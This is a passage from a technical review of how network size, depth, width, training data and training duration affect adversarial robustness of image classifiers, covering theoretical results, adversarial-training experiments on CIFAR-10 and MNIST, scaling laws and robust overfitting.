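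The effect of depth depended on how the weights were initialised. In the lazy regime, extra layers improved robustness with LeCun initialisation, which sets the variance of each weight to one over the number of inputs to its neuron. Extra layers reduced robustness with He initialisation, which uses twice that variance, and with the NTK initialisation common in theoretical work.

ReLU removes about half of a random signal's squared size. He initialisation compensates with a factor of two in the weight variance, which LeCun initialisation lacks. After ten layers, a LeCun network's initial output and gradient are therefore about 2⁵ = 32 times smaller than a He network's. A smaller gradient counts as robustness in Zhu and colleagues' measure, but if the score gaps shrink equally, the decision boundary does not move. Some of the apparent benefit of depth may therefore be only a change of scale.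 Random nearby points are also a much weaker test than perturbations chosen by an attacker, so Zhu and colleagues' work does not contradict Hassani and Javanmard's.

### Perturbations that leave the true score unchanged

Vilucchio and colleagues worked out which errors rise and which fall with over-parameterisation for a linear classifier that sees p noisy features computed from d hidden variables. The true label depends on a linear score of the hidden variables. The attacker perturbs the hidden variables. They compared three errors:

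- The robust error is the usual one, which allows every perturbation within the budget.
- The consistent robust error counts only perturbations that leave the true score unchanged, and it includes inputs that were wrong before the attack.
- The consistent boundary error counts only inputs that were right before such a perturbation and wrong after it.

They used adversarial training with the best strength and weight decay. Over the moderate range of p/n they plotted, the consistent robust error fell as the number of features grew, and fell faster with more data. The robust error and the consistent boundary error stayed roughly constant or rose slightly.

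The consistent robust error is the clean error plus the consistent boundary error, so the two consistent errors can move in opposite directions. Suppose extra features reduce the clean error from 20% to 15% and raise the boundary error from 10% to 12%. The consistent robust error then falls from 30% to 27%. The larger model is right more often under attack, although the attack makes more of its correct answers wrong.

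As p/n goes to infinity, both trends reverse, so the consistent robust error rises and the consistent boundary error falls. The lower boundary error is not an improvement, because the classifier's correlation with the true rule goes to zero and its clean accuracy approaches chance, leaving fewer correct answers for an attacker to overturn. Vilucchio and colleagues suggest that these reversals may help explain why experiments on large networks disagree. They saw the same qualitative trends when they trained two-layer ReLU networks on the same artificial data.

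### Noisy labels in very wide networks

How long training lasts can matter more than width. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, studied regression with very wide networks in the lazy regime, trained normally on noisy labels. They keep the input dimension d fixed while n grows, and they measure the expected worst squared error when an attacker can move the input by up to r:

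$$R=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le r}|\hat f(x')-f^*(x)|^2\Big],$$

where f* is the true function.

If training stops at the right time, this error shrinks at the rate

$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)}+r^{2\min(1,s)},$$

where s measures how smooth f* is and must exceed d/2. No method can achieve a better rate, so extreme width does no harm here. If training continues until the network fits the noisy labels, the error is instead at least a constant times log(n rᵈ), and it grows without limit as n rᵈ does.

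The quantity n rᵈ is roughly the number of training examples within the attacker's reach. A network that interpolates must reproduce the noisy label at each of them, so the attacker can move the input to the one with the largest noise. Among 1,000 Gaussian noise values, the largest squared value is typically more than ten times the variance. The same attack works on any model that fits the labels exactly, whatever its size. Hou and colleagues also show that a specially designed interpolating method with vanishing clean error (a case of benign overfitting) still has unbounded error under attack.

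Their experiments show the expected U-shaped curve, in which error under attack falls and then rises during training. The rise is steep in one dimension, but the error levels off on five-dimensional data and on a medical dataset with ten variables. The theory accounts for this difference because, with 400 examples and r = 0.05, n rᵈ is 20 in one dimension but about 0.0001 in five, so an attacker in five dimensions can hardly ever reach a training example. Photographs have thousands of dimensions and lie much further apart than standard perturbation budgets, so the logarithmic growth is unlikely to apply to them directly. The spikes that the network needs to fit wrong labels could still cause errors nearby.

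### Conflict with the claim that robustness needs many parameters

None of these results contradicts the universal law, which holds that a small network cannot fit noisy labels smoothly. Vardi and colleagues' robust network has n neurons with d weights each, which is about the size the law requires. The theorems of Vardi, Frei, Wang and their colleagues contradict the converse claim that enough parameters will make a trained network robust. Frei and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves.

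The clustered data conflict with the looser claim that every robust classifier needs about nd parameters. One neuron per cluster is enough for a robust network, so about 31,000 weights are enough for ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, however many examples there are. With 50,000 examples, nd would be 154 million. The law itself does not apply here because the labels contain no noise.

Ribeiro and Schön, Hassani and Javanmard, and Vilucchio and colleagues study how error on new data changes with model size. Their results count against any general rule that larger models are more robust, but they neither establish nor refute a minimum size. Zhu and colleagues say their findings on width are consistent with the law, although they measure average changes in output. The theorems on random networks apply to networks before training. Hou and colleagues show that when an attacker can reach the noisy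 examples, extra parameters cannot remove the harm from fitting noise.

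## Experiments that vary the size of a network

Experiments can test these arguments by training the same kind of network at several sizes and attacking each one. The results depend heavily on the training method. Normal training does not optimise for resistance to perturbations, so any robustness that comes with size is a by-product. In adversarial training, which does optimise for resistance, extra parameters can help a network fit the perturbed images.

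### Normally trained networks

In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each at ten widths from under-parameterised to over-parameterised. They used small training sets of 3,000 digits for MNIST and 20,000 photographs for CIFAR-10. They then attacked 1,000 test images with PGD at five L2 budgets and plotted the error rate against the budget.

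Clean error did not rise with width, and under attack the widest networks made far fewer errors than the narrow ones. This held for all three architectures and for L-infinity attacks. AutoAttack gave the same ordering, and none of Pintor and colleagues' six indicators detected a failed attack. Increasing width continued to reduce error under attack after clean accuracy had stopped improving, so better clean accuracy does not seem to explain the whole effect.

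The PGD settings raise a doubt, however. The attack took 100 steps of size 0.001. If each step has an L2 length of 0.001, the attack can move an image by at most 0.1, which is less than 12 of the 15 budgets. The formula that Gupta and colleagues give uses the sign of the gradient, so each step would instead change every pixel by 0.001. A hundred such steps give an L2 norm of up to 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 on MNIST and 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.5 on CIFAR-10. That is enough for every budget except the largest, which was 3.0 for the convolutional MNIST networks. (In practice the limit on MNIST is lower, because most pixels of a digit are already black and can't get darker.)

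The second reading is more likely. One of the six indicators checks whether the loss is still changing in the last ten steps, and an attack that had covered only a fraction of its budget should have triggered it. AutoAttack also chooses its own step sizes, so the ordering of the networks does not depend on this setting.

The small scale is a more lasting limitation. The largest perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.30, compared with 0.5 on RobustBench. A larger budget would probably have reduced every normally trained network to almost zero accuracy and hidden the differences between them, so the results show that wide networks are less fragile than narrow ones, but not that they are robust. Interpolating 3,000 digits also takes far fewer parameters than interpolating 60,000, and the effect of width may differ on full training sets. With 1,000 test images, an error rate near 50% has a standard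 error of about 1.6 points, so small differences between neighbouring widths could be due to chance.

Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, reached a similar conclusion with weaker tests. He trained 26 small convolutional networks, with roughly 10,000 to a million parameters, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing). Each was trained five times and attacked with FGSM and 20 steps of PGD. Accuracy under attack generally rose with size, but the gains levelled off, and some larger networks were less robust than smaller ones.

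Borji's main measure averages clean and robust accuracy, so part of the trend comes from larger networks classifying clean images better. When he divided by clean accuracy, the trend weakened but did not disappear. He did not use AutoAttack or check for failed attacks. His PGD steps can move a pixel by at most 0.16 from its starting point, about half the usual MNIST budget of 0.3. Borji says his results support Bubeck and Sellke's law, but notes that the law uses the L2 norm, while his attacks use the L-infinity norm.

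Enlarging a normally trained network improves its robustness much less than adversarial training does. Mądry and colleagues also found that larger normally trained networks resisted one-step attacks better, especially at small perturbation budgets. But their largest MNIST network, trained normally, fell from 99.2% accuracy on clean digits to 6.4% under FGSM at a budget of 0.3. With adversarial training, the same architecture kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest PGD attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts.

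### A minimum size for adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues argue that adversarial training needs a larger network because the decision boundary has to be more complicated. A straight line that separates two sets of points may still cut through the small squares around them that contain all the allowed perturbations, in which case the boundary has to bend to separate the squares.

Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny MNIST network that had convolutional layers of two and four filters and a hidden layer of 64 units, and repeatedly doubled all three numbers. Four doublings give 32 filters, 64 filters and 1,024 units, or about 3 million parameters. Robust accuracy jumps from about 10% to about 90% after two doublings, at about 200,000 parameters. Bubeck and Sellke compare this jump with their law.

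Below this size, training against PGD failed. The networks gave the same answer for every digit, although networks of the same size classified digits well after normal training. The jump therefore separates networks that learned nothing useful from networks that learned the task. It is unclear whether the small networks could not represent a robust classifier or whether SGD did not find one.

Above this size, the loss on perturbed images kept falling as the networks grew. Perturbations computed on other networks also became less effective.

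On CIFAR-10, the researchers compared an ordinary ResNet with a version ten times as wide, and again the wider network did better. Comparing only two widths cannot show where the benefit stops. Later researchers found that the benefit depends on how the network is trained.

### Width, clean accuracy and stability

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, asked which part of robust accuracy improves with width. (This is a different group from Wu, Huang and Zhang, who proved the law without isoperimetry.) Robust accuracy is the share of images that are correctly classified and stable, meaning that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. Wu and colleagues call the share of images that are stable, whether or not they are correctly classified, perturbation stability.

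Their training objective also has two parts:

$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big[\ell(x+\delta,y)-\ell(x,y)\big].$$

With λ = 1, this is ordinary adversarial training. TRADES replaces the bracketed term with its own stability penalty, and λ here corresponds to 1/λ in the earlier TRADES formula.

Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. The width factor multiplies the number of channels, so a network with factor 10 has about a hundred times as many parameters as one with factor 1. The first three rows of the table use the same λ for every width, and the last three use the best λ for each. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

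| Width factor | λ | Clean accuracy (%) | Stability (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Correct answers that survive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3 | 69.3 | 47.8 | 63 |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4 | 68.3 | 54.5 | 64 |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9 | 67.3 | 54.2 | 64 |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8 | 71.9 | 48.0 | 65 |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6 | 72.0 | 55.6 | 68 |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2 | 72.0 | 56.4 | 69 |

At λ = 6, wider networks are more accurate on clean images but less stable. Increasing the width factor from 5 to 10 slightly lowers robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbations and need a larger λ to compensate.

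The advice about λ is well supported, but for TRADES the conclusion about vulnerability is weaker than it looks. At λ = 6, the narrowest network is stable on 69.3% of images and both stable and correct on 47.8%, so it is stable but wrong on 21.5%. For the widest network this figure is 13.1%. At both widths, around nine in ten wrong answers are stable, compared with fewer than two in three correct ones. This is probably because the attack raises the loss on the true class, which does little to change an answer that is already wrong. A network that makes fewer mistakes therefore loses stability because it has fewer stable mistakes. The last column shows that correct answers survived the attack about equally often at all three widths.

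Wider networks are less stable under ordinary adversarial training. At λ = 1, 62% of the narrowest network's correct answers stayed correct under attack, compared with 59% for the two wider networks. Raising λ to 2 increased the widest network's robust accuracy from 50.1% to 55.8%. Using the same λ for every width can therefore understate how robust a wide network can be.

Wu and colleagues use lazy training to explain the loss of stability. They prove that the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is at most of order √(mH), where m is the width and H the depth. This upper bound does not prove that the gradient itself grows with width, but they also estimate the largest gradients near training images and find that these are generally larger in wider networks.

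Their remedy is to tune λ on a thin network, rather than separately at each width, and record the ratio of the clean loss to the penalty at the end of training. When they train a wide network, they raise λ whenever the ratio falls below that value and lower it whenever the ratio is above. For factor 10, λ settled at 16.4 and the network reached 56.5% robust accuracy in 50 GPU hours, including the tuning. Trying six values by hand took 192 hours and reached 56.4%.

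The gain also held under AutoAttack, with robust accuracy of 54.7% for the new method and 53.1% for the published TRADES network of the same architecture. With extra unlabelled images, a 28-layer network reached 60.0% at width factor 10 and 61.8% at factor 20. Doubling the width, which roughly quadruples the number of parameters, therefore added only 1.8 percentage points.

### Where in the network to add parameters

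The same number of parameters can also improve robustness more in some layers than in others. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, using WideResNet-34-10, a 34-layer network with width factor 10. It has three stages of five blocks each. The number of channels doubles from one stage to the next, so the last stage holds about three-quarters of the parameters.

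One study adversarially trained 125 networks on CIFAR-10, covering every combination of one, three, five, seven or nine blocks in each of three stages. Some networks with about 20 million parameters were more robust under PGD than networks with over 80 million. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy varied by around six points depending on how the blocks were distributed across the stages.

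The best network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third. It had 22 million parameters, about half as many as the standard design, which ranked 45th. The top five networks all had one or three blocks in the third stage. When Huang and colleagues changed one stage at a time, removing blocks from the first or second stage lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the third raised it. But removing the third stage entirely lowered it by about two points compared with the standard network.

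Reducing the last stage's width factor from 10 to 4 had a similar effect. Accuracy under PGD rose from about 52% to about 54%, and the narrower network had only 17 million parameters. Huang and colleagues then kept these proportions and scaled the widths of all three stages together.

| Scale | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 80.6 | 50.9 |
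| 0.5 | 4.3 | 84.3 | 54.1 |
| 1 | 17.1 | 87.0 | 55.0 |
| 1.5 | 38.3 | 87.7 | 55.3 |
| 2 | 68.1 | 88.1 | 55.4 |

A network with 4.3 million parameters does better than the standard network, which has more than ten times as many. The first fourfold increase in parameters adds 3.2 points, the next adds 0.9, and the last adds 0.4. With the 50,000 original training images, robust accuracy levels off at about 17 million parameters, while clean accuracy keeps improving up to a somewhat larger size.

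Huang and colleagues attribute the effect to smoothness. Assuming random Gaussian weights, they prove an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant that grows with width and depth. They also measured how much the outputs of each block changed under attack. Narrowing the first stage made that stage smoother but not the whole network. They suspect that the last stage matters more because it is closest to the output.

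The search's results call for some caution because it selected the best of 125 networks by their accuracy on the test images, which favours lucky runs. It also trained every network with the same settings, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the largest networks would have done better with a stronger penalty.

The advantage remained when the networks were of similar size. After ordinary adversarial training, a network of 68 million parameters with a narrow last stage reached 50.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.2% for a standard design of 66 million. With TRADES, the figures were 53.5% and 51.8%. Narrowing the last stage of VGG-11, an older network, cut it from 9.2 to 5.8 million parameters and raised its accuracy from 39.8% to 40.7%.

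*RobArch* (2023) reports a similar pattern in networks with four stages. The most robust network had 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks in successive stages, so depth increased up to the third stage and then dropped. Networks with five stages were less robust than those with three or four, and networks with six were much less robust. Combining the best individual settings for width did not produce the best network, so the effects of separate choices are not additive.

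### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size, the amount of data and sometimes other quantities. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted such laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters. They trained the networks on 5 to 100 million artificial images from generative models, and most runs used each image only once.

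They also varied the quality of the images, which they measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). This compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value is better. The generators' FID ranged from 1.65 to 35.5. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training images, one of their three versions of the law is

$$L = E' + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}.$$

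L is the TRADES loss, which combines clean and adversarial performance. A, α and β are fitted constants, while B′ and E′ also depend on image quality. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as the training set grows. E′ is the loss that remains no matter how large both become. The law predicted the loss well on two sets of generated images that the researchers had not used to fit it.

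Adversarial training in these experiments took about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. For a given amount of computation, a larger network must therefore be trained on fewer images, and the law can be used to find the best balance. With good images, the best number of parameters grows as the 0.48 power of the computation and the best number of images as the 0.52 power. With ten times the computation, the best network has about three times as many parameters and is trained on 3.3 times as many images.

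The best balance between network size and number of training images depends on the quality of the images. For the lowest-quality generator, another version of the law gave exponents of 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for images, so a tenfold increase in compute is best used for 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as many images. Extra images from that generator add little, so enlarging the network helps more.

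The scaling laws implied that the previous record holder, WideResNet-70-16, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. It had 267 million parameters and 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network of 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.6%.

Their best network, WideResNet-94-16, reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.7% on clean images, a record at the time. They trained it on 500 million samples. Judging from the sizes of shallower versions, it has about 365 million parameters, more than four times as many as the 79-million-parameter network. It also used much more computation than that network, but gained only 2.1 points.

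### The predicted limit and the human comparison

The fitted laws also predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect artificial images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best GPUs of 2024. By their formula, their best network took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. The predicted plateau is therefore a rough estimate, because it extends the fitted curve by almost nine orders of magnitude and assumes generated images of a quality that nobody has produced.

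The researchers looked for independent evidence by testing people. AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team tried to classify the perturbed versions of these images, and then the clean ones. On average, they classified about 64% of the perturbed images correctly, roughly a quarter less than for the clean ones. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau.

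Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted the image. An image counted as valid if at least two of four classifiers (the three people and GPT-4) chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, such as seeing a different animal. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.5% and estimated human accuracy to 96.5%.

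This undermines the assumption that a perturbation of up to 8/255 never changes an image's class. The assumption fails most clearly for robust networks, because an attack has to make more meaningful changes to an image to fool them. As networks improve, a growing share of the attacked images they still appear to misclassify may be ones whose class the attack has changed.

However, three members of the research team are a very small sample, and they may have been unusually good or bad at recognising tiny blurred photographs. The attack was designed to fool the network, so the 90.5% does not measure how well people would resist perturbations designed to fool them. Removing invalid images only from those the network got wrong can raise its score but not lower it. The agreement between the two estimates of 90% is suggestive, but both are too uncertain for it to be strong confirmation.

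### Separating size from data and computation

Leaderboards are a poor guide to the effect of size because their entries differ in many ways at once. The top two entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, for example, have the same architecture and size (WideResNet-70-16). The first was trained with 50 million artificial images and has a robust accuracy of 42.7%. The second adds to that trained network an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal values. Its robust accuracy is 44.8% under AutoAttack, but this apparent gain of two points came from a weak test, since a stronger attack lowers the figure to 42.3%, slightly below the first network's.

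Controlled experiments suggest that data can matter more than size. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the standard network of 66 million parameters reached 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained with TRADES. The same network reached 61.0% with 500,000 additional images and a training method designed to use them, though the new method may account for part of the gain. In their PGD tests with the original training set, making the network 64 times larger added only 4.5 points.

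Wu and colleagues found a larger effect of size. With the best λ for each width, accuracy under PGD rose by 8.4 points between width factors 1 and 10, and most of that gain came between factors 1 and 5. The results are compatible if very small networks benefit most from extra parameters and larger ones need more or better data to benefit further, as the scaling laws imply.

No experiment can change a network's size while holding both data and computation fixed, because computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training images. A larger network therefore either uses more computation on the same number of images or sees fewer images for the same computation. Huang's and Wu's groups compared networks trained on the same number of images, while Bartoldson and colleagues compared networks of 79 and 267 million parameters trained with the same computation.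 This is one reason why a larger network can do better in one paper and worse in another.

A fitted law comes closest to isolating the effect of size, because it has a separate term for the number of parameters, N. The best size is not sharply defined, since a network with half the optimal number of parameters can reach the same predicted loss by training on more images, with only about 10% more computation. These estimates apply to WideResNets on CIFAR-10, and Bartoldson and colleagues say they still need testing on other datasets and architectures, such as vision transformers on ImageNet.

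## Robust overfitting and the need for data

Adversarially trained networks often resist attacks on their training images far better than attacks on new images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 until it fitted the whole training set even under attack. Its test accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% with one. The robust generalisation gap, which is the error under attack on new images minus the error under attack on training images, was about 50 points.

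Robust overfitting occurs when further adversarial training keeps lowering robust training error but raises robust test error. A large gap between the two errors can exist without it. Large networks seldom have this problem in ordinary training, where clean test error usually stays level or improves long after they have fitted the training data. Robust overfitting also differs from catastrophic overfitting, which occurs when training uses a one-step attack such as FGSM. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes catastrophic overfitting as a sudden drop in accuracy under multi-step attacks to nearly zero. A stronger attack reveals this failure even on the training images, whereas robust overfitting appears only on images outside the training set.

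### Training curves and early stopping

Rice, Wong and Kolter (*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, 2020) trained a WideResNet with width factor 10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, tenfold after 100 epochs and again after 150. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though robust training error kept falling. They found the same pattern on other datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

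| Dataset and budget | Robust error, best (%) | Robust error, end (%) | Clean error at best robust checkpoint (%) | Clean error, end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, L-infinity 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

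In the first four rows, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose, so clean accuracy did not reveal the robust overfitting. The ImageNet figures come from further training of a published network and fluctuated widely between epochs.

Early stopping means keeping the weights from the epoch with the lowest error on images held out of training. With early stopping, plain adversarial training did as well as TRADES. The best checkpoint from plain adversarial training had a robust error of 42.3%, compared with the 43.4% published for TRADES on the same architecture and under the same 20-step PGD attack. The published TRADES result also came from an early checkpoint, and when Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Much of the apparent advantage of TRADES had therefore come from comparing its early checkpoint with a late one from plain adversarial training.

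Choosing the checkpoint by its test error slightly underestimates the error, because the test images influence the choice. A ResNet-18 checkpoint chosen with 1,000 validation images held out from training had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest test error.

Rice and colleagues then tried standard remedies for overfitting on the same ResNet-18, including cutout, which hides a random square of each training image, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

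| Method | Robust error, best (%) | Robust error, end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7 | 46.9 (chosen checkpoint) |
| L1 penalty on the weights | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| Weight decay | 46.4 | 51.4 or 55.2 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 40.2 | 47.1 |

Only the extra images clearly improved on early stopping, and only at the best checkpoint. Penalties strong enough to stop the overfitting also kept the network from fitting the task well. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not remove the overfitting, and their best checkpoints were worse. The paper gives two different final values for weight decay.

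### Width and training time

Widening a network and training it for longer both make it easier to fit the training data, but widening lowered robust test error while longer training raised it. Rice and colleagues trained 28-layer WideResNets of many widths and found robust overfitting at every width, but the widest networks had the lowest robust error at both the best and last checkpoints. Increasing the width factor from 10 to 20 lowered robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% at the best checkpoint and from 51.4% to 48.8% at the last.

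The final error also showed double descent as width increased. The second descent began at a width factor of about 5, well before the networks could fit the training set under attack. Double descent across widths can therefore occur alongside robust overfitting during training. In these experiments, increasing network size neither caused robust overfitting nor prevented it.

Comparisons of network size depend on which checkpoints are used. For the network with width factor 10, the choice of checkpoint changes robust error by 8.2 points, while doubling the width changes the best robust error by only 1.4 points. Comparing the best checkpoint of one network with the last checkpoint of another could easily reverse the apparent effect of size.

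### What changes late in training

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares the best and last checkpoints on individual test images. When images lost their robustness between the two, the network still classified the clean versions correctly, but with smaller margins. The paper proposes that the network keeps the robust features it has learned but also memorises noise in the training images, and that an attacker can exploit its sensitivity to that noise. This explanation fits Rice and colleagues' finding that clean error hardly changes, although smaller margins do not by themselves prove that memorised noise is the cause.

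*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is mild at an L-infinity perturbation budget of 2/255 and more severe at larger budgets. The paper examines the features that networks learn for each class as a possible cause, whereas earlier explanations concerned noisy labels or the losses of individual training examples.

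Unstable training is another possible explanation. A small change in the weights can make a different perturbation the worst one, so the gradient of the worst-case loss can jump. Xiao and colleagues, whose theory *PRBench* (2025) summarises, assume that the gradients at two settings of the weights differ by at most β times the distance between the settings, plus a constant η. The constant allows for the jumps and adds a term proportional to η to their bound on the generalisation gap. A larger budget lets the worst perturbation change more, which would fit the pattern on CIFAR-10. However, an upper bound cannot show that the gap has to be large.

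Newer remedies include softening the labels and training the network to tolerate small adversarial changes to its weights. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* also proposes a single framework, DOM, for ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting.

### How many examples robust learning needs

Stopping early still leaves robust error far above clean error. Schmidt and colleagues argue that part of this difference comes from a shortage of training examples, which no training method can overcome. Their main model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, with inputs drawn from

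$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta,\ \sigma^2 I),\qquad \|\theta\|_2 \approx \sqrt d,$$

so each class is a Gaussian cloud around θ or −θ. The noise level σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). A single labelled example is then enough for a linear classifier with a clean error of at most 1%. To keep the error that low under an L-infinity attack of size ε, a linear classifier needs at most a constant times

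$$n \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

examples, for ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4.

In an example with d = 160,000, close to the number of values in an ImageNet image, every entry of θ is +1 or −1 and σ = 10. The classifier's weight vector w is the training example multiplied by its label, so each weight is ±1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. On a new input from class +1, the score averages 160,000 with a standard deviation of about 40,000, so fewer than one prediction in 10,000 is wrong.

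An attacker with ε = 0.25 can lower this score by ε‖w‖₁. The weights have an average size of about 8, nearly all of it noise, so the attack lowers the score by about 320,000 and flips almost every prediction. Averaging 16 examples reduces the noise in each weight to 2.5 and the average size of the weights to about 2.2. The attack then lowers the score by about 86,000 and leaves almost all predictions unchanged.

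Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. They draw θ at random, so a learner can get information about it only from the examples. Let z be the learner's best estimate of θ after n examples. Subtracting z from inputs of class +1 and adding it to inputs of class −1 makes the two classes indistinguishable to anyone who has only those examples. If no entry of z is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker is allowed to make this change, and no classifier learned from the examples can beat chance. The entries of z are very likely to be this small when n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d. Adding parameters cannot help, because the examples do not contain enough information about θ.

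However, the result depends on the data. In a second model, every input value is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each value to +1 or −1 before classifying undoes every L-infinity perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer to MNIST networks greatly reduced the examples they needed to be robust. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

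Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On all three, the networks needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it on clean images. The difference was easiest to see on SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, because clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) calls this difference the sample complexity gap.

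### How many parameters robust test accuracy needs

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, attribute the difficulty to network size instead. They prove that a network with about nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can classify n training examples of dimension d without error under attack if the classes are far enough apart. This is the same order as in the universal law of robustness. They also prove that, for some data, low robust error on new inputs requires a number of parameters exponential in d, even when a linear classifier makes no errors on clean inputs.

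A small version of their construction has three input values and ε = 0.1. The first two values place each point on a 5 by 5 grid, and the third is just above one half for one class and just below it for the other. A flat plane separates the classes perfectly, but an attacker can push any point across it. A robust classifier therefore has to ignore the third value and work out the class from the grid position. If the classes are assigned arbitrarily, it must store 25 answers. With 3,072 input values, the grid has 5³⁰⁷¹ positions, or about 10²¹⁴⁶. The number of arbitrary labels a network can store grows only polynomially with its parameter count, so the network must be exponentially large. This remains true even if the classifier may get a small constant share of the answers wrong.

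Li and colleagues conjecture that practical networks have low robust test accuracy because of this limit, not because of poor training algorithms. Their theorem only weakly supports this, because it concerns the worst possible assignment of classes, and the classes of photographs are presumably much more regular. In the worst case, no realistic training set could include the arbitrary label at each of 10²¹⁴⁶ positions, so learning would fail for lack of data at any network size.

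They also consider data on a smooth surface with k dimensions, where k is much smaller than d. The required size is then roughly exponential in k instead of d. They cite an estimate of about ten dimensions for MNIST, which makes the required size much smaller. But this version assumes that the attacker stays on the surface, and real attacks on images don't have to.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, show that the exponential requirement can be removed if the probability of each class changes smoothly enough across the input space. A number of parameters proportional to n is then enough to construct networks that fit the training data almost perfectly under attack and still have low robust test error. They also assume that the classes are at least twice the perturbation budget apart, that the budget is small, and that,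 at every input, one class is clearly more likely than the other.

The separation condition appears to hold for CIFAR-10. Shi and colleagues cite a minimum L-infinity distance of about 0.21 between images of different classes, more than three times the 0.063 that a budget of 8/255 requires. Smoothness is much harder to check, because class probabilities cannot be determined from one label per image. Ambiguous photographs would also violate the last condition. Shi and colleagues prove only that such networks exist, so adversarial training may still find others that fit the training data equally well but are fragile on new images.

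### Convergence and harmless overfitting

Theory explains why wide networks can reach low robust training error. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) studies lazy training, with each layer's weights confined to a small region around their initial values. It proves that, at some point in training, the loss under the attack used comes within a chosen tolerance of the lowest worst-case loss in that region. The problem stays manageable because the network is nearly linear in its weights there, even though the attack may behave erratically. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) proves convergence for ReLU networks without forcing the weights back into the region after each step.

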